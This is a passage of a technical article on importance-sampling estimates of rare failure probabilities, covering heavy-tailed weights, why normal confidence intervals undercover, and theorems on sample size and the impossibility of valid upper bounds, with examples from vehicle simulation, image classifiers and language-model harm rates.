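# Confidence intervals and diagnostics for importance-sampling estimates with heavy-tailed weights

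## Estimating a small failure probability from weighted samples

Importance sampling is a Monte Carlo method for estimating an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. Engineers and statisticians use it mainly for rare events. To estimate a small failure probability, they sample from a distribution under which the system fails often. They give each failure a weight that corrects for the change of distribution, count each non-failure as zero, and average these values over all samples. The usual confidence interval is computed from the spread of the same values, so it is reliable only if the run includes the failures with the largest weights. If those failures are so rare that a typical run contains none of them, the interval can be narrow and lie entirely below the true probability.

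### Three systems that seldom fail

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, ran a driving policy (the software that steers and brakes a car) in a simulator to estimate how often it gets dangerously close to another vehicle in ordinary highway traffic. The randomness comes from the other cars, whose positions, speeds and driving styles vary from run to run. The researchers modelled the driving styles on recordings of real traffic. A run counts as dangerous when the smallest time to collision falls below a threshold.

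*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives a smaller example, using a neural network with two layers of 20 neurons that recognises digits with about 95% accuracy. The experiment adds Gaussian noise to each of the 784 input values of one image that the network labels correctly, then estimates the probability that the network mislabels the noisy image. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define robustness more generally as the probability that a network violates a stated property under a chosen model of its inputs.

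A language model can have a failure probability on a single fixed input, because it draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution that depends on the text so far. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable token, an automated judge rated its answers to 1.6% of the requests as harmful. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. The probability of harm is therefore small but not zero for many requests, and at a million queries a day, a probability of 10⁻⁶ means one harmful answer a day on average.

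In all three problems, a random object x (a traffic scene, a noisy image, or a text) follows a nominal distribution p, and the failure probability μ is the probability that x fails. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that μ is meaningful only to the extent that p can be estimated. A confidence interval for μ accounts only for sampling error, so it does not widen if p describes the traffic inaccurately.

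### The cost of plain simulation

The obvious method draws N samples from p and reports the fraction that fail. Each sample contributes 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so the fraction has variance μ(1−μ)/N. Its standard error relative to μ is

√((1−μ)/(Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(Nμ).

The expected number of failures in N samples is Nμ. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or N ≈ 100/μ samples. That is 10⁸ samples for μ = 10⁻⁶ and 10¹¹ for μ = 10⁻⁹. Owen (2018) uses the second case to motivate importance sampling in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*. If each sample is a full driving simulation or a long text, few laboratories can pay for that many.

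Small runs usually contain no failures. With μ = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 samples, for example, the chance of this is about 90%. The estimate and the standard error computed from the data are then both zero.

### Sampling from q and weighting back

Importance sampling draws from a proposal q instead of p. For a sample x from q, the importance weight is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

so a traffic scene that q produces a thousand times as often as p does gets a weight of 1/1000. The weighted failure term z is w(x) if x fails and zero otherwise. The estimate of μ is the average of these terms:

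μ̂ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)/N.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to μ over repeated runs, provided q is positive wherever p puts failures. The proof takes two lines (for continuous x, read integrals for sums):

E(z) = Σ q(x)·p(x)/q(x), over every failing x with q(x) > 0

= Σ p(x), over every failing x with p(x) > 0, = μ.

The second line uses the condition. If q gives zero probability to some failures, the first line leaves them out, and the average converges to the part of μ contributed by failures that q can sample, which is always less than μ. Angell and colleagues require q to be positive wherever p is, which is more than the proof needs. Owen recommends this stronger condition as the safer choice because it works for any quantity one might want to average.

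How good can q be? The ideal proposal is p restricted to the failures and divided by μ. Every weight then equals μ exactly and a single sample gives the answer, but one needs μ to build it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, measure the distance from this ideal with a formula that splits the variance in two. Write r for the probability that a sample from q fails. Then

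Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [(1−r)/r + χ²/r].

The first part is large when failures are rare under q. In the second part, χ² measures how unevenly q amplifies the failures. It is zero if q makes every failure more probable by the same factor, and it grows with the square of the mismatch. If r = 1/2 and χ² = 0, the relative standard error is 1/√N, so 100 samples give the 10% precision for which plain simulation needed 10⁸ at μ = 10⁻⁶.

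We can easily count how often samples from q fail, but χ² is harder to observe because its largest contributions come from failures that q under-represents, and a run seldom contains those. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can look uniform even when q badly under-covers other ways of failing.

So far the weight has been something one can compute exactly. That holds in the three examples, since a language model reports the probability of each token it draws, and a simulator's designer chooses the distributions. Bayesian statisticians are often less lucky and know p only up to a constant factor. They use the self-normalized form,

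μ̃ = (z₁ + … + z_N)/(w₁ + … + w_N),

in which the unknown constant cancels. It has a small bias of order 1/N, and it needs q to be positive wherever p is, failures or not, because the denominator has to average over all of p. It also suits rare events less well. Owen shows that its best proposal sends only half of its samples into the failure region, and his lower bound on the variance, applied to a rare event, puts the relative standard error at no less than about 2/√N. That can still be far better than plain simulation.

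### The standard error and the normal interval

To attach an uncertainty to μ̂, the usual recipe treats the terms z like any other data:

s² = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − μ̂)², standard error = s/√N.

The normal interval is μ̂ ± 1.96·s/√N.

Importance sampling works well in an example from Owen's slides, which estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random duration takes more than 70 days. A plain run of 10,000 samples produced two such overruns. Owen then made the four tasks on the critical path (the chain that sets the finishing date) four times as long on average, drew 200,000 samples and reweighted them. The new estimate was 3.2×10⁻⁵, about a sixth of the plain run's estimate. Its standard error was 3.6×10⁻⁷, which gives a normal interval from about 3.13×10⁻⁵ to 3.27×10⁻⁵. Plain simulation would need about 250 million samples for the same standard error.

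We judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval that contains μ in only 80% of repetitions undercovers. Plain simulation can avoid undercoverage because the number of failures follows a binomial distribution whatever μ is. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) notes that the exact binomial interval always has at least its stated coverage but is wider than necessary as a result. Weighted terms have no such fixed distribution, so the normal interval relies on the central limit theorem.

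For independent samples, the theorem requires the terms z to have a finite second moment (the average of z² under q). The estimation error divided by the standard error then approaches a standard normal distribution as N grows. The theorem gives only this limit, not the N needed for a good approximation. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (Yao and Tikhonov, 2026) lists the ways in which the estimated variance can mislead. If the true variance is infinite, s² is still finite in every run but estimates nothing. If the variance is finite but the weights are very uneven, a few extreme weights dominate s² even more than they dominate μ̂, because s² squares them. For the self-normalized form, s² also ignores the bias.

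The errors in μ̂ and s are also dependent, because one huge term raises both. A run without such a term gives a low estimate together with a small standard error. Owen similarly warns that, when combining several rounds of importance sampling, it is unsafe to weight each round by its estimated precision, because the estimated variance typically correlates with the estimate.

### The tail index

Statisticians describe how heavy the upper tail of the weights is with a single number, the tail index k. For large t, the chance of a weight above t falls like

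t to the power −1/k.

With k = 1/4, the chance that a weight exceeds t falls like 1/t⁴, and with k = 2/3 it falls only like 1/t^1.5. The m-th moment of the weight (the average of its m-th power) is finite when m is below 1/k and infinite when m is above it. The variance is infinite when k is at least 1/2, and the mean is infinite when k is at least 1. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, add a threshold at k = 1/3, below which the third moment is also finite and the approach to normality is faster. They also argue that the value of k is more informative than whether the variance is finite, because convergence slows gradually as k rises, with no abrupt change at 1/2.

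If p and q are proper distributions and q covers p, the weights p/q average exactly 1 under q, because the sum of q·(p/q) is the sum of p. Their true mean therefore cannot be infinite, so an estimate of k above 1 from a finite run is a sign of how badly that run represents the tail, not a property of the exact weights.

Which tail to measure also depends on the estimator. The plain estimate uses only the weights of samples that fail, so very large weights on other samples do not affect it. They do affect the self-normalized estimate, which divides by the sum of all the weights.

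### Where heavy tails come from

A large weight means that p gives some x far more probability than q does. The textbook cause is a proposal whose tails are thinner than those of p. If both are normal distributions with the same centre, Yao and Tikhonov note, the weights have infinite variance as soon as the variance of q is half that of p or less. Owen singles out a normal q for a p with Student-t tails as a choice to avoid. Vehtari and colleagues use two exponential distributions, hardly an exotic pair, and show estimates that still make big jumps after 100,000 draws. (Their caption gives 1 and 1/3 as the rates of p and q, which would bound the weights at 3. The infinite variance follows if these are the means, and k is then 2/3.)

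For a failure probability, the comparison has to hold inside the failure region, and a proposal can go wrong there without having thin tails in the textbook sense. Owen runs a popular adaptive search for q on two independent standard normal variables, with failure defined as the larger one exceeding 6. The system can fail in two equally probable ways, and the search moves q towards one of them. A run of a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss the other, so the estimate comes out at about half of μ. The estimate is still unbiased, because q does reach the other region roughly once in a billion samples. Its variance is also finite, because the weights between two normal distributions of equal spread have finite moments of every order.

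Sequences add a cause of their own. The weight of a text is the product of one ratio per token,

w = [p(token 1)/q(token 1)] · [p(token 2)/q(token 2)] · … ,

where each probability depends on the tokens before it. Small discrepancies compound. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens multiplies to about 17,000, and 0.95 at each gives about 0.00004. The same arithmetic applies to any simulation in which q alters the random choice at every step. Angell and colleagues limit the damage by drawing only the first tokens from a modified, less safe version of the model and letting the original finish the text, so that every later ratio equals 1. They also mix the two models at each token, which bounds each ratio but leaves the bound on the product growing exponentially with length; a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of complete texts from p, bounds the whole weight.

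A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length can produce only finitely many texts. If q gives all of them some probability, there is a largest weight and the variance is finite. But the vocabulary of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A run samples almost none of them, and over the range it does sample, the weights can behave as if their variance were infinite.

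## Calculations that show why the normal interval misses

A failure problem with a single random variable is simple enough to solve exactly. The solution shows how much of μ comes from weights that a run of a given size seldom contains, and where the normal interval falls when those weights are missing.

### An example with an exact answer

Let p be the exponential distribution with rate 1, and let the system fail when x exceeds a threshold γ. Then μ = e^(−γ). Let y = x − γ be the amount by which a failing sample exceeds the threshold. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, y is also exponential with rate 1 among the failures under p.

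For the proposal q, take γ plus an exponential variable with rate λ above 1. An engineer might choose this on the reasoning that most failures only just cross the threshold. Every sample from q fails, but the crossings are too short, with an average of 1/λ instead of 1. The weight of a sample is

w = e^(−γ−y) / (λ·e^(−λy)) = (μ/λ)·e^((λ−1)y).

It exceeds tμ when y exceeds ln(λt)/(λ−1). Under q, the chance that y exceeds a level v is e^(−λv), so for t of at least 1/λ

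P(w/μ > t) = (λt)^(−λ/(λ−1)) = (λt)^(−1/k), with k = 1 − 1/λ.

This is a Pareto distribution, which follows a power law from its smallest value upward, so the tail index is exactly k. The threshold γ no longer appears, so the relative error is the same whether μ is 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹².

The typical largest weight is the level that one sample in N is expected to exceed. Setting the probability above to 1/N gives

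typical largest weight = (μ/λ)·N^k = (1−k)·N^k·μ.

A sample has a larger weight than this when y exceeds (ln N)/λ. To find how much of μ such samples contribute, we go back to p, under which a fraction e^(−(ln N)/λ) of all failures lie that far out. Hence

share of μ beyond the typical largest weight = N^(−1/λ) = N^(−(1−k)).

When λ = 4 and N = 1000, k is 0.75 and the typical largest weight is about 44μ. A sample has to cross the threshold by more than 1.73 to have a larger weight than that. Only one in a thousand samples from q crosses it by that much, compared with 18% of the failures under p. The table gives the same quantities for other proposals.

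| λ | k | Typical largest weight, N = 1000 | Share of μ beyond it, N = 1000 | Share of μ beyond it, N = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.25 | 4.2μ | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 16μ | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 44μ | 18% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 50μ | 50% | 25% |

The typical largest weight is nearly the same in the last two rows, although the missing share rises from 18% to 50%. The largest observed weight alone is therefore a poor guide to how much is missing.

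The variance is infinite when λ is 2 or more, as in the unshifted exponential pair of Vehtari and colleagues. Making the crossings under q too long does much less harm than making them too short. They are too long when λ is below 1, and then no weight exceeds μ/λ. With λ = 1/4, the crossings are four times too long and the relative standard error is 1.13/√N, or 3.6% at N = 1000, whereas crossings four times too short give an infinite variance.

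### The interval in a run without a large weight

The chance that none of 1000 samples exceeds the typical largest weight is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or 37%. In such a run with λ = 4, the weights come from the Pareto distribution cut off at 44μ. Their average is about 0.82μ, since 18% of μ lies beyond the cut. Their average square is about 3.83μ², so s is about 1.78μ and the standard error about 0.056μ. These values give the normal interval

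0.823μ ± 1.96 × 0.056μ, or from 0.71μ to 0.93μ.

The whole interval lies below the true probability. Individual runs vary around these averages, and some of their intervals reach μ, but the typical one does not. Nothing in the output looks wrong, because every sample failed and the relative standard error is about 7%.

About one run in ten contains a weight above 250μ. Suppose a run has one weight of exactly this size and otherwise resembles the runs just described. The extra weight adds only 250μ/1000 = 0.25μ to the estimate, but it adds 62.5μ² to the average squared weight, which was below 4μ² without it. The estimate becomes 1.07μ, and the interval runs from 0.57μ to 1.57μ. This interval contains μ but is more than four times as wide as the interval for those earlier runs.

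When a sample misses a large weight, the standard error therefore falls far more than the estimate, and the interval is narrowest in the runs whose estimates are too low. This pattern comes from the long upper tail of the weights. For normally distributed data, the sample mean and variance are independent, so a low estimate is as likely as a high one to come with a wide interval.

Can a larger run fix this? With a million samples and λ = 4, the share beyond the typical largest weight falls to 3.2%. But 37% of runs still contain no weight above that level, and the typical interval in those runs goes from about 0.947μ to 0.990μ. It misses again, because the interval shrinks as fast as the shortfall. For k between 1/2 and 1 and large N, the two are

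shortfall ≈ N^(−(1−k))·μ,

half-width ≈ [1.96·(1−k)/√(2k−1)] · N^(−(1−k))·μ.

At k = 0.75 the factor in brackets is about 0.7, so the half-width is always smaller than the shortfall. The factor is below 1 for every k above about 0.69. For smaller k, the typical interval in these runs still contains μ but is centred too low.

### What replaces the normal limit

The concern with infinite variance goes back to *Bayesian Inference in Econometric Models Using Monte Carlo Integration* (Geweke, 1989), which sets out conditions under which an importance-sampling estimate converges and its accuracy "may be assessed reliably". Convergence needs only a finite mean, which the exponential example has for every λ, but a standard error based on a normal limit also needs a finite variance. *Testing the assumptions behind the use of importance sampling* (Koopman and Shephard, 2003) summarises Geweke's position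 as a rule to use the method only where one can prove that the weights have a finite variance. A later version of that work, *Testing the assumptions behind importance sampling* (Koopman, Shephard and Creal, 2007), lists many econometrics papers that assume this condition without proving it, and explains that checking it can be hard in high dimensions.

If k lies between 1/2 and 1, the estimation error still has a limiting distribution, but a stable law takes the place of the normal. Stable laws are the distributions that keep their shape when one adds independent copies and rescales the sum. The normal is the only one with a finite variance. As Vehtari and colleagues explain, the limit here has stability parameter 1/k, and the error shrinks in proportion to

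N^(−(1−k)) instead of N^(−1/2).

With k = 0.75, the error shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples instead of 4 times, and one more decimal digit takes 10,000 times as many instead of 100 times. At exactly k = 1/2, the variance is infinite but the limit is still normal, and the error shrinks like √(log N/N).

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a theoretical paper on prediction sets built from reweighted data, derives a limit of this kind and describes where its randomness comes from. After division by a scale that grows like N^k, the largest weights do not settle down to fixed values. In the limit they behave like

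Γ₁^(−k), Γ₂^(−k), Γ₃^(−k), … ,

where Γ₁, Γ₂ and so on are the arrival times of random events that occur at an average rate of one per unit of time. The first arrival is sometimes very early, and the largest weight is then enormous. In an ordinary average each observation matters less and less as N grows, which is why the details of its distribution wash out and leave a normal limit. Here the few largest weights keep a fixed part in the error at every N.

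This stable law is strongly skewed. By a standard formula for such laws, the probability that the estimate falls below μ tends to k. This is one half at k = 1/2, as for a normal limit, but at k = 0.75 three runs in four underestimate the failure probability. The estimate is still unbiased, because a few runs are much too high. Vehtari and colleagues quote an approximation for the upper quantiles. Scaled to the example with λ = 4 and N = 1000, it puts about one run in a hundred above 2.4μ.

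The self-normalized estimate converges at essentially the same rate. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) proves a bound for any bounded quantity, which includes the failure indicator. If the weights have a finite moment of order m, with m between 1 and 2, the mean absolute error is at most

C·N^(−(1−1/m))

for every N. Because m can be anything below 1/k, the exponent can come as close to 1−k as one likes. The bound gives a rate but no usable interval, because the constant C depends on a moment of the weights, which has to come from somewhere other than the run.

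### Finite variance is not enough

Geweke's condition excludes the exponential example when λ ≥ 2. A second exact example shows that the normal interval can do even worse than in the first, although the condition holds.

Suppose p makes all coordinates of x independent standard normal variables, and failure depends only on the first. Let q be perfect in the first coordinate, sampling it from p restricted to failures, but shift the mean of every other coordinate slightly. Every sample then fails, and the first coordinate contributes a factor of exactly μ to the weight. The others contribute the ratio of two normal densities that differ only in their means, a pair that Yao and Tikhonov analyse. The logarithm of this ratio is linear in the coordinates, so it is normally distributed and the weights are log-normal. Their standard deviation on the log scale, σ, is the length of the shift vector.

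Small shifts in many coordinates can produce a large σ. A shift of 0.4 in each of 56 coordinates gives σ = 3, even though none of these coordinates affects whether failure occurs. Yao and Tikhonov use a shift of 0.4 in 50 dimensions in their benchmarks, which would give σ = 2.8 if the spreads were equal. Language models can produce similar weights, because the log weight of a text is a sum with one term per token. If these terms were independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, the log weight would be roughly normal with σ = 3 after 225 tokens.

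All moments of a log-normal distribution are finite, so the central limit theorem applies. To find what a run misses, start from the distribution under q, where ln(w/μ) is normal with mean −σ²/2 and standard deviation σ. (The mean has to be −σ²/2 for w/μ to average 1.) Let z be the standard normal quantile that one draw in N exceeds. The typical largest weight then satisfies

ln(w/μ) = −σ²/2 + zσ.

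Multiplying a normal density in ln(w/μ) by w/μ moves its centre up by σ² and leaves its spread unchanged. The share of μ above this level is therefore the chance that a normal variable with mean +σ²/2 exceeds it:

share of μ beyond the typical largest weight = 1 − Φ(z − σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A second multiplication by w/μ gives the share of the average square, 1 − Φ(z − 2σ).

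With σ = 3 and N = 1000, z is 3.09 and 46% of μ comes from weights above the typical largest weight, compared with 18% in the exponential example with infinite variance. For the average square, the share is 99.8%. The true standard error of the estimate is 2.8μ, and a user who knew this would see at once that the run is useless. But in the 37% of runs with no weight above the typical largest, the standard error computed from the data is typically about 0.12μ, and the normal interval runs from about 0.30μ to 0.77μ.

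At N = 10⁶, only 4% of μ lies beyond the typical largest weight, but 89% of the average square still does. In a run without a larger weight, the estimated standard error is therefore about a third of the true value, 0.09μ. The typical interval from such a run is 0.90μ to 1.02μ, which contains μ. More samples eventually help here, unlike in the exponential example with λ = 4. The number needed rises steeply with σ, because half of μ lies beyond the typical largest weight when z = σ. This happens at about 740 samples for σ = 3 and a billion for σ = 6.

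*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which uses importance weights to estimate how a learning system would have behaved under different settings, warns that when the variance is very large but finite, convergence may be too slow to justify the usual interval.

Koopman and Shephard rework an example from Geweke that shows how hard it is to tell the two situations apart. A statistician observes 6 successes in 69 trials and wants the posterior distribution of the success probability under a uniform prior. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on 6/69 with the usual standard error. The weights have finite variance because they are bounded: the success probability lies between 0 and 1, and the normal density never falls to zero on that range. Koopman and Shephard's tests, which examine the largest weights, nevertheless indicate that the variance does not exist. When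 the weights are scaled to have mean 1, a direct calculation puts their variance at about 10²⁴. Almost all of it comes from success probabilities near 0.8, about 21 standard deviations from the proposal's centre, where no run will ever draw a sample. A finite run therefore behaves as if the variance did not exist, and the tests detect this behaviour.

The normal interval can miss even when the proposal has heavier tails than p. Vehtari and colleagues took a standard normal p and a Student-t proposal with seven degrees of freedom and the same variances. The weights are bounded in any number of dimensions. With 10,000 draws in 128 dimensions, all but a few weights were practically zero, and by 512 dimensions the error shrank only at about the rate N^(−1/4). In 1024 dimensions the largest possible weight was about 2×10⁷⁷, and the largest observed weight was far below it. A bound on the weights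 guarantees that the normal interval works with enough draws, but that number is practical only if the bound is moderate.

### The skewness correction

For milder tails one can calculate how far the coverage of the normal interval departs from its stated level. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, quotes a formula from Hall, in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, for an upper limit, the estimate plus z standard errors. Let α be the stated coverage, z the corresponding normal quantile, φ the standard normal density and g the skewness of the weighted terms (their third central moment divided by the cube of their standard deviation). To first order,

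coverage of the upper limit ≈ α − g·(2z² + 1)·φ(z) / (6√N).

Everything in the correction except g is positive, so positive skewness makes the upper limit cover less often than stated. This is a milder form of the effect of the large weights. The covariance between the sample mean and the sample variance equals the third central moment divided by N, so with positive skewness a low estimate tends to come with a small standard error, and both lower the upper limit. A high estimate tends to come with a large standard error, which pulls the lower limit back below μ.

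At the upper end of a 95% interval, α = 0.975 and z = 1.96, so the correction is 0.085·g/√N. For plain simulation, g is about 1/√μ, so the correction is about 0.085 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, Nμ. With 100 expected failures, the correction is less than one percentage point.

At the lower end of the interval the correction has the same size and the opposite effect, so the two cancel in the coverage of the interval as a whole. What remains is a smaller term,

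coverage error ≈ (2φ(1.96)/N) · (0.14κ − 2.12g² − 3.35),

where κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight based on the fourth moment. The exponential example with λ = 1.25 shows what the cancellation hides. Here k = 0.2, g = 4.6 and κ = 71. At N = 1000 the two-sided formula gives a coverage of about 94.5%, which looks excellent. To first order, though, the interval lies entirely below μ in 3.7% of runs and entirely above it in 1.3%. Someone who wants to know whether a system fails too often cares about the upper end, and there the error rate is about half as large again as the stated 2.5%. Two-sided coverage is therefore the wrong summary for a safety claim, even where the normal approximation works fairly well.

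The correction depends on the skewness, which requires a finite third moment and therefore a tail index below 1/3. Hall and Jing (1995), in *Uniform Coverage Bounds for Confidence Intervals and Berry-Esseen Theorems for Edgeworth Expansion*, also establish the order of the coverage error of normal intervals for distributions with a finite third moment. Even when the skewness is finite, the correction can fail at large sample sizes. Log-normal weights with σ = 3 have a skewness of about 730,000. At N = 10⁶ the formula would lower the coverage probability by 62, but a probability can fall by at most 1, so the expansion is meaningless at that sample size. The correction shrinks to one percentage point only at about 4×10¹³ samples.

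Estimating g from the run does not help in such a case. The skewness of any N numbers is at most roughly √N, a maximum reached when one value is larger than the rest and the rest are equal. The estimated correction to the probability of a miss at the upper end of a 95% interval therefore cannot exceed about 8.5 percentage points. But in the log-normal example with N = 1000, the normal interval lies entirely below μ in 37% of runs.

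## Theorems on what no interval or diagnostic can detect

With log-normal weights, half of μ comes from weights so large that a run needs about 740 samples to expect even one of them when σ = 3, and about a billion when σ = 6. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) derive a general formula for the number of samples an accurate estimate needs, and prove that a small estimated variance is no evidence that a run has that many. An older theorem shows that, without outside knowledge about the weights, no statistic computed from the run gives a valid upper bound on μ.

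### How many samples an accurate estimate takes

The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a failure probability it is

D = the average of ln(w/μ) over failures drawn from p.

An ideal proposal gives every failure the weight μ, so D is then zero. Let P denote probability over failures drawn from p. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that with N = e^(D+t) samples, for t ≥ 0, the average size of the relative error |μ̂/μ − 1| is at most

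e^(−t/4) + 2·√P( ln(w/μ) > D + t/2 ).

Conversely, with only N = e^(D−t) samples, the chance that μ̂ reaches (1−δ)μ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P( ln(w/μ) ≤ D − t/2 )/(1−δ).

The two bounds meet near e^D only if ln(w/μ) is close to D for almost every failure. If it typically differs from D by about s, a sample size well above e^(D+s) is enough and one well below e^(D−s) is too small. In a system with n independent parts, D grows like n and s only like √n, so the threshold is sharp on a logarithmic scale. The paper's abstract gives the required sample size as approximately e^D and omits s.

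For log-normal weights, D = σ²/2 and s = σ, so the headline rule gives 90 samples when σ = 3 and 66 million when σ = 6. It takes 8 and 15 times as many to expect one draw among the large weights that account for half of μ. A 10% relative standard error, which depends on the variance, would take 810,000 and 4×10¹⁷ samples, so the divergence gives a closer estimate of the real requirement than the variance does.

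The shifted-exponential example with λ = 4 is less kind to the rule. There ln(w/μ) = 3y − ln 4, and y is exponential with rate 1 among failures drawn from p, so

D = λ − 1 − ln λ = 1.6, and e^D = 5 samples.

At N = 5, two thirds of μ lies beyond the typical largest weight. The rule fails because the standard deviation of ln(w/μ) is 3, nearly twice D. Chatterjee and Diaconis's full bound includes this spread, but it is very loose here. At N = 1000 it only limits the average relative error to 105%, which is more than the 100% error of an estimate of zero. The bound falls to 10% at about 5×10¹³ samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to make their bounds tight, and a more careful calculation for this example shows that 80,000 samples are enough for 10%.

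Xi'an objects on similar grounds in *importance sampling with infinite variance*, a blog reply to the paper. The post plots 250 long runs for the exponential pair that corresponds to λ = 2, and several still make huge jumps late in the run. For the pair that corresponds to λ = 10, the true mean lies outside the range of all the plotted estimates. The headline rule gives a sample size of about 800 in that case, but half of the weighted total still comes from weights larger than the largest one a sample of that size typically contains.

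Two figures in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rare-event example are wrong, apparently because of a sign error. The example estimates the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin by tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. They give a probability of about 7×10⁻⁴⁶ and a required sample size of about 10²⁸. Adding up the binomial terms gives μ = 1.5×10⁻¹⁷ and D = 1.65, so e^D is again about 5. No weight exceeds 6.8μ, and about 500 samples give a relative standard error of 10%.

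Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the two bounds with an exact condition. Consider a sequence of problems, perhaps with ever rarer failures, and a sample size N for each. The relative error tends to zero in probability if and only if

w/(Nμ) → 0 in probability, for a failure drawn from p.

A single failure with weight Nμ would add μ to the estimate, so the condition requires that almost no real failure have a weight that large. They also show that observing many failures is necessary but not sufficient for convergence. If ln(w/μ) can exceed D by an arbitrarily large amount, there are sample sizes at which the expected number of observed failures goes to infinity but the estimate does not converge.

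All these results describe failures in terms of draws from p, which the user cannot obtain. Chatterjee and Diaconis likewise say that people use importance sampling because they do not understand the target distribution well enough to compute D.

### A variance test that passes too early

In practice, users often stop when the estimated variance falls below some tolerance ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this can happen at a sample size unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. Applied to the relative error of a failure probability, their theorem is as follows. For every p, q and failure event, there is a sample size

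N ≤ ε⁻²·2^(1+ε⁻³)

at which s²/(Nμ²), the squared standard error relative to the true μ, is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε.

(The printed theorem fixes N before p and q, which would make one N work for every problem. That cannot be right: if the weight is Nμ with probability 1/N and zero otherwise, the estimated variance is large in 63% of runs. The authors' commentary, that the test passes at or before a size that depends only on ε, fits the version given here.)

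The limit on N does not depend on p or q, while the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large. A test that passes by a fixed N in every problem therefore passes too early in problems that need more than N samples.

Sorting the weights by size shows why. At sample size N, weights far below Nμ add little to the standard error, and weights far above Nμ rarely occur, so the test is likely to fail only if weights in some band around Nμ contribute a good part of μ. As N grows, this band moves up through the possible weights. The contributions of separate bands cannot total more than μ, so after enough bands, one must contribute very little. When Nμ reaches that band, the test passes, even if most of μ comes from larger weights.

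The limit has no practical use, since at ε = 0.1 it is about 2×10³⁰³. Chatterjee and Diaconis call the result a conceptual proof and add an example with realistic numbers. They take the number of heads in 100 tosses, with a 70% chance of heads under the target and 50% under the proposal, and estimate the total probability, which is 1. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small up to a million samples, even at sample sizes where the estimate is far off. At 1000 samples, there is a 41% chance that no draw has more than 65 heads, although the probability of more than 65 heads under the target is 84%. A typical run with no such draw gives an estimate of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.06.

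The theorem covers the standard error divided by the unknown μ, but users usually divide by μ̂. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that such self-normalized versions have the same problem, but they have not proved it. They also expect the problem with an estimated divergence, or with any diagnostic whose accuracy depends on importance sampling having worked. They suggest using the largest weight's share of the total weight instead.

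### Why no valid upper bound exists without further assumptions

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, showed that no interval for a mean, normal or otherwise, can have guaranteed coverage over a large class of distributions and still be useful. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates the conditions on the class, which are mild: every distribution in it has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a confidence set is certain to be bounded below for at least one member, then at any sample size the class contains distributions for which its coverage is arbitrarily close to zero. By symmetry, the same is true of sets bounded above. The result also covers procedures that decide from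 the data when to stop sampling.

The class of all distributions with finite variance meets these conditions, so knowing that the variance is finite does not help. As a consequence, Zhu and Duchi (2026) state in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, a one-sided test that wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean also detects a real violation at most 5% of the time, however large the violation.

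Weighted failure terms are never negative, so their mean cannot take every real value and the theorem does not apply directly. Its argument still works for upper bounds. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), a paper on checking properties of random systems by simulation, uses an event with a tiny probability τ and a value of v/τ, which alone contributes v to the mean.

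Suppose U is an upper bound that covers the mean with probability 95% for every distribution of non-negative terms. Let F be any such distribution, and modify it by replacing each term with v/τ with probability τ = 10⁻⁶. The new mean is at least v, so U must be at least v in 95% of runs from the modified distribution. But with N = 1000, 99.9% of those runs contain no replaced term and are distributed like runs from F. Under F itself, U must therefore be at least v in about 94.9% of runs. This share approaches 95% as τ shrinks, and v can be any number, so a valid upper bound must be infinite in at least 95% of runs, even if F is well behaved.

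For a failure probability, the user also knows p and q, and that the answer cannot exceed 1. A term of size v/τ is possible only if p/q is that large somewhere, so the argument fails if the weights have a known upper bound below v/τ. If they have no upper bound, or only an extremely large one, a run cannot establish a useful bound.

### Lower bounds survive

The modification raised the mean by adding a rare, large term. Nothing similar can lower it, because no term can be below zero. Markov's inequality turns this into a confidence bound. For a non-negative estimate with mean μ,

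P(μ̂ ≥ 20μ) ≤ 1/20.

So, with probability at least 95%, μ is greater than 0.05·μ̂ for any tail index and any sample size. The bound is weak and does not improve as N grows. From an estimate of 10⁻⁶, we can conclude only that μ is above 5×10⁻⁸.

Zhu and Duchi study valid tests that do improve with N. To test whether the mean is at most m, one of them computes

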